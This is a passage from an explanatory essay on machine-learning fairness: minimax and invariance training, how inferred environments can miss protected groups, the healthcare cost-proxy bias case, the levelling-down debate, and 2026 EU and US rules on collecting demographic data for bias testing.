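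Their algorithm reweights groups much as Group DRO does, but fits a new model in each round and picks one of these models at random for each prediction. They compared it with an algorithm that equalises errors across groups. On the COMPAS reoffending data, group errors ranged from about 29.5% to 32.5% with the minimax algorithm and from 38% to 39% with the equalising one. On bicycle hire data, with seasons as groups, equalising raised the errors for autumn and winter without lowering any others. These comparisons used training data, so they show how each objective affects the errors in fitting, but not how the models perform on new data.

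A minimax objective can still permit unnecessary harm. In the two-group example, a model with 60% accuracy in both groups has the same largest error as one with 90% in A and 60% in B. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) minimises the largest error first, then the second largest, and so on, which selects the model with 90% in A. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* rules out the model with 60% in both groups by considering only solutions in which no group can improve without another losing.

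The two kinds of objective also differ in acceptance decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. In the model in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), putting more weight on equality can lower the advantaged group's acceptance rate, but putting more weight on the worst-off group never lowers any group's rate.

### When giving up a feature pays

Minimax training minimises the worst-group loss only over the groups in the training data. If a feature's relation to the label reverses after deployment, a model that still uses the feature can fail for every group. Makar and D'Amour use this possibility to defend fairness constraints on performance alone, as long as performance includes accuracy in populations where the model may later be used.

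A simple calculation shows when the trade pays. Let $a$ be the accuracy with the feature in today's population, $a'$ the accuracy after the relation changes, and $v$ the accuracy of the invariant model in both. If a share $q$ of future predictions will come after the change, giving up the feature raises average accuracy when

$$q>\frac{a-v}{a-a'}$$

With the Coloured MNIST accuracies (85% and 10% for colour, 75% for shape), giving up colour raises average accuracy if more than 13% of future images resemble the test set. If the concern is the worst possible population, giving up a feature is worthwhile if a plausible change would make $a'$ lower than $v$. If no plausible change would do that, giving up the feature is never worthwhile for a model that is more accurate with it today.

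Giving up a feature for the sake of invariance can help one group and not another. Suppose the feature in the original example may later agree with the label for only 10% of each group, and the only invariant prediction is a constant. Giving up the feature then raises average accuracy for B if more than 20% of predictions are made after the change, but for A only if more than 50% are.

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether this trade is worthwhile. In an example from *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023), a model constrained to follow the causal structure had higher error on familiar data but lower error when the correlations between features changed. However, *When Shift Happens* (2025) reports that standard models matched or beat IRM, Group DRO and risk extrapolation under shift in recent benchmarks on real tabular data. It links this to the fact that the inputs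 usually cause the label in such data, so the shifts may seldom be of the kind that justifies higher error on familiar data.

A model does not always have to give up the unstable features completely. Diaz and colleagues combined original scans with stable features, randomly hid some of these inputs during training, and compared the results with using the stable features alone. With the best rate of hiding for each dataset, the combination did better on validation scans from all six datasets, by 0.5 to 5.9 points on a 100-point measure of how well the predicted and true outlines overlap. When the researchers hid nothing, the combination did worse than the stable features alone on three of the six, and the network relied heavily on the original image.

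## What fairness asks that an inferred partition cannot supply

The fifth premise of the argument from invariance to fairness is that the equality obtained is the one fairness requires. The equality must meet the right criterion, such as sufficiency or separation. It must also hold between the groups that matter and concern a label worth predicting, neither of which an inferred partition guarantees.

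### Inferred groups need not be protected groups

Suppose a model makes predictions about 900 people from a majority and 100 from a protected group. It is wrong about 10% of the majority and 30% of the protected group. EIIL's search, if it runs to completion, puts the mistakes in one environment and the correct predictions in the other:

| | Model wrong | Model right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 90 | 810 | 900 |
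| Protected group | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Three-quarters of the people in the badly served environment belong to the majority, and 70% of the protected group is in the well-served one. Suppose a new model has a 10% error rate in both environments, or 100 mistakes in total. If 30 of those mistakes are still in the protected group, its error rate is still 30%, while the majority's has dropped from 10% to 7.8%. Accuracy is equal across the inferred environments, but the gap in error rates between the majority and the protected group has grown.

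Whether an inferred partition helps a protected group depends on why the model makes its mistakes. If the group suffers from the same shortcut as everyone else in the first environment, removing the shortcut helps the group too. If the group's mistakes have a separate cause, the majority's mistakes outnumber them. In an illustration by Lahoti and colleagues, the errors cluster in one region of a plot, so anyone could find them without knowing the groups, but real errors may be more scattered.

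Few studies appear to measure how well inferred groups match demographic ones. Creager and colleagues plotted the makeup of each environment for Waterbirds, which has no demographic groups. On CivilComments, their environments were the toxic and the non-toxic comments. If 28% of the comments about Black people are toxic, as in the collection that Adragna and colleagues describe, the other 72% share an environment with most comments about everyone else. Other methods have come closer on photographs in which the group was visible. The clusters in the SAGE study matched gender well on CelebA, and the multiaccuracy auditor singled out dark-skinned women without access to skin-colour labels.

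The best reply to this objection is that inference can find groups nobody thought to list. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 combinations, far more than any law names. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) presents Slice Finder, a tool that searches for combinations of feature values where a model's loss is clearly higher than on the rest of the data. Users do not have to name the sensitive features in advance, and each slice has a readable description, so a person can judge whether it points to discrimination. Creager and colleagues suggest that inferred environments could also reveal such discrepancies, but leave this to future work.

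Small groups limit what such a search can establish. In the experiments in *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (2020), most intersections were empty, so fairness could not be estimated for them. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) compares false positive rates across every combination of religions that a comment mentions. Some combinations are so rare that the estimates are very noisy, so the published results use a weighted measure that is more stable but gives less weight to harm to the smallest groups.

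Searching also produces false alarms. Suppose a model has a true error rate of 20% in each of 100 groups, and the data contain ten people from each. By chance, about three of the groups will have an observed error rate of 50% or more. A search can identify groups to investigate, but someone then has to confirm the finding on new data.

### An unjust label can pass every test

Some harms don't show up in a model's errors because the model accurately predicts a label that is itself flawed. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to select patients for extra care. By industry estimates, tools of this kind are applied to about 200 million people a year. The algorithm predicted future healthcare costs as a proxy for health needs.

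Cost understated the needs of Black patients because, with unequal access to care, health systems spend less on them than on equally sick white patients. At the same risk score, Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Correcting the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

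According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, the cost predictions were equally good for Black and white patients. Comparing the groups' errors would therefore have revealed nothing. To see why, let $H$ be a patient's need and $C$ the recorded cost, and suppose that $C=H$ for white patients but $C=0.75H$ for Black patients. A score $S$ that predicts cost perfectly satisfies

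$$\mathbb E[C\mid S=s,\ \text{Black}]=\mathbb E[C\mid S=s,\ \text{white}]=s$$

This is sufficiency, with cost in place of a yes-or-no label. But the average need at that score is $s$ for white patients and $s/0.75\approx1.33s$ for Black patients, a third higher. The model predicts the recorded label perfectly, so EIIL has no errors from which to infer a partition. If the shortfall is the same in every hospital, so is the relation between score and cost, and the invariance constraint holds.

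If the shortfall differs between hospitals, invariance training can make matters worse. Suppose half the patients at every level of need are Black, and Black patients receive all the care they need at one hospital but only three-quarters of it at another. Patients with a need of 4 then cost 4 on average at the first hospital and 3.5 at the second, so illness looks like an unstable predictor of cost. If needs stay the same from year to year, last year's cost predicts next year's exactly at both hospitals. Invariance training would therefore keep past cost and discard illness, the feature that measures need.

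The remedy in the real case was to change the target. Chicago Booth reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost with health, including the number of active chronic conditions. This reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, though Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* puts it at 84%.

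Any method trained to predict cost, including ERM and Group DRO, would have had the same error, so it is not a fault of invariance in particular. Data can also help people choose a better target. The study of implicit and explicit biases compared active chronic conditions, avoidable costs and total costs as outcomes, using a sample of 1,024 patients balanced by race. But the comparison required each patient's race and a more direct measure of health than cost, and an inferred partition supplies neither.

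Creager and colleagues concede that new algorithms may be unable to reverse unfairness that comes from how people define a task or collect data, and they cite the study by Obermeyer and colleagues as an example. They also warn against "blind 'solutionism'", citing *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, Boyd and colleagues, 2019). They write that a technical remedy can be useless or harmful if it ignores the society around the system. In the acknowledgements to the 2023 thesis, Creager also observes that technical research on social harms often leaves out context that matters.

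### Future errors and present complaints

In the first version of their paper, Creager and colleagues described the ultimate goals of domain generalisation and fairness as closely aligned. Their example is a hospital that uses medical images to diagnose COVID-19 in two populations. At first, most patients in the first population are ill and most in the second are well, so a classifier can be accurate by recognising which population a patient comes from. Later the outbreak moves and the pattern reverses.

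Suppose there are 100 patients from each population, with 90 ill in the first and 10 ill in the second. A classifier that calls everyone in the first population ill and everyone in the second well is 90% accurate. When the illness rates are reversed, its accuracy falls to 10%. If the images contain good evidence of the disease itself, a model that ignores population membership avoids this drop and also treats the two populations more fairly.

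But the ten ill patients in the second population already have grounds for complaint, because the classifier misses all of them on account of the population they belong to. That would be unfair even if the outbreak never moved, whereas for domain generalisation the classifier's fault is the error expected in a future environment. The two aims lead to the same remedy here because the same feature causes both problems.

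Some fairness complaints are not about a model's errors. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) argue that a more accurate model for predictive policing would leave many ethical concerns unresolved. It could even hide structural problems, such as officers who do not live in the neighbourhoods they police. They also note that discrimination by employers can make it harder for a disabled person to repay a loan. A lender that predicts repayment equally well for everyone then passes that discrimination on. Kusner and Loftus recommend developing such systems with the people they are likely to affect, which can include deciding not to automate a decision.

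Which groups deserve protection is also a social question. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020), which Creager and colleagues cite, criticises treating race as a fixed attribute of individuals when it is a product of social relations and institutions. A model may serve people with blurred photographs as badly as it serves an ethnic minority. Someone who divides the data by error sees two similar groups, and needs history and law to explain why worse service means something different for the minority. Inference can still reveal unlisted harms, and finding a new group can start a debate about whether it deserves protection, but the size of the group's error rate cannot settle that debate.

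### The argument over levelling down

Some fairness methods level down in experiments. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that levelling down is rarely acceptable. They call the field's habit of measuring only the gap between groups "strict egalitarianism by default".

Suppose a screening system detects 80% of cancers in one group and 60% in another, and a developer equalises the rates by lowering the first to 60%. The system now misses 200 more of every 1,000 people with cancer in the first group, and nobody in the second group gains. Mittelstadt and colleagues object that this harms people for no purpose in a field where good performance is valuable in itself. They add that it shows a lack of equal concern for the people affected, undermines solidarity and contributes to stigma.

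Mittelstadt and colleagues base their legal argument on the difference between formal and substantive equality. Formal equality means equal treatment, which a detection rate of 60% for everyone achieves. Substantive equality requires actually improving the position of disadvantaged people. They take substantive equality to be the aim of equality law, so they regard levelling down as a wasted opportunity even where it satisfies a mathematical definition of fairness.

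They also argue that levelling down does not meet the standards of many theories of justice. Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, and sufficientarians want everyone to have enough. Neither has any reason to prefer 60% for both groups to 80% and 60%. Pluralist egalitarians, who value equality alongside other goods, would have to weigh the gain in equality against the 200 missed cancers.

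There is still a serious case for equality as an aim. The philosopher Larry Temkin, whose *Inequality* (1993) Mittelstadt and colleagues cite, holds that inequality can be bad in one respect even when removing it would benefit nobody. On this view, levelling down can be wrong overall and still achieve something of value.

A more practical argument applies when the good is scarce. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* stresses that extra-care programmes have limited places. If a hospital selects more Black patients, it has to select fewer white ones, but the places go to sicker people. The objection to levelling down does not apply to this redistribution, because Mittelstadt and colleagues restrict that objection to losses that have no causal link to gains for the disadvantaged group. The same reasoning covers jobs and university places, where giving more to one group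 leaves less for another.

One could also defend a temporary loss as a way to force improvement. A regulator might ban the screening system until it detects 80% of cancers in both groups, which would leave everyone worse off in the meantime but give the developer a reason to collect better data. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider levelling down for the sake of social change, but conclude that researchers in the field do not do the measurement and analysis needed to justify it.

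Their own proposal is to "level up" with minimum rate constraints:

$$\min_f L(f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad r_g(f)\ge r_{\min}\ \text{ for every group } g$$

where $L(f)$ is the overall loss and $r_g(f)$ is a rate that matters to group $g$, such as the share of cancers detected. With a minimum of 75%, the first group can keep its 80%, and the developer has to raise the second group's rate by 15 points. A gap of five points may remain. Raising the detection rate usually costs some accuracy, since flagging more people also means more false alarms. Someone also has to choose the minimum. The minimax objective of Diana and colleagues avoids that choice, but the result may still fall short of an acceptable standard.

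A minimum rate protects only the groups the developer applies it to. If those groups are environments inferred from mistakes, the second group in the screening example has no guarantee of its own. Invariance training across such environments could also lower accuracy for a protected group without anyone noticing.

### Checking needs group data, and the law on collecting it

Checking whether a model treats protected groups fairly requires knowing who belongs to them, at least for a sample. Researchers who train without group labels still use them to evaluate the result. Lahoti and colleagues describe the difficulty this creates for lenders, who face rules against both discrimination and the use of demographic data in their decisions. The European Union and the United States have moved in different directions on this problem in 2026.

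EU law treats data on race, religion, health and sexual orientation, among others, as special categories that organisations may process only on specific legal grounds. Sex and age are not among them. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act provided a legal ground for processing special-category data to detect and correct bias, but only for providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, deleted that paragraph and inserted a new Article 4a.

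Article 4a extends the permission to organisations that deploy high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The regulation's preamble explains that harmful bias can also arise in how an organisation uses a system, or in tools outside the high-risk category, such as some that score applications for public permits. The processing must be strictly necessary, and an organisation has to meet all of these conditions:

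- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively;
- it limits reuse of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation;
- it restricts access to authorised people and documents that access;
- it does not let other parties see the data;
- it deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that comes first;
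- it records why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

Under the first condition, an organisation might have no right to process protected data if inferred groups could replace protected ones. Evidence that inferred groups can miss protected ones therefore supports the legal case for collecting group data. The ban on others accessing the data seems to make independent audits harder.

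Article 4a gives the newly included organisations this permission without obliging them to look for bias. Article 10 will oblige providers of high-risk systems to do so, but the same regulation postponed that duty to 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk by their use and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by product safety law.

Critics disagree with the EU about how safe the new arrangement is. The National Law Review reports that in January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies recommended that such processing still be allowed only where strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards. The final text keeps the strict necessity test, but *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, lists special-category data among the areas where the regulation weakens or complicates safeguards.

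*§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B, bars US lenders from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, with certain exceptions. For loans secured by the applicant's home, lenders generally have to collect some of this information so that regulators can monitor lenders. A lender may also ask as part of a "self-test" of its own compliance, but it must then tell applicants that they need not answer and that the law forbids it to discriminate based on their answers.

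In April 2026, the CFPB also weakened the incentive to run such tests by removing the "effects test" from Regulation B and stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, which is liability for a neutral policy that disadvantages a group without intent to discriminate. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, effective 21 July 2026. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, but lenders now have less reason under this law to check whether a shortcut unintentionally makes their model work worse for one group.

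A lender that cannot record race may find environment inference attractive because it needs only data the lender already has. But without race data, the lender also cannot easily check whether the method worked. A self-test partly solves this problem, because checking takes far fewer group labels than training. If a model is 90% accurate for one group and 85% for another, a sample of 1,000 people from each estimates the difference with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, which is enough to detect the gap reliably. The estimate can still be biased if people who decline to answer differ from those who answer.
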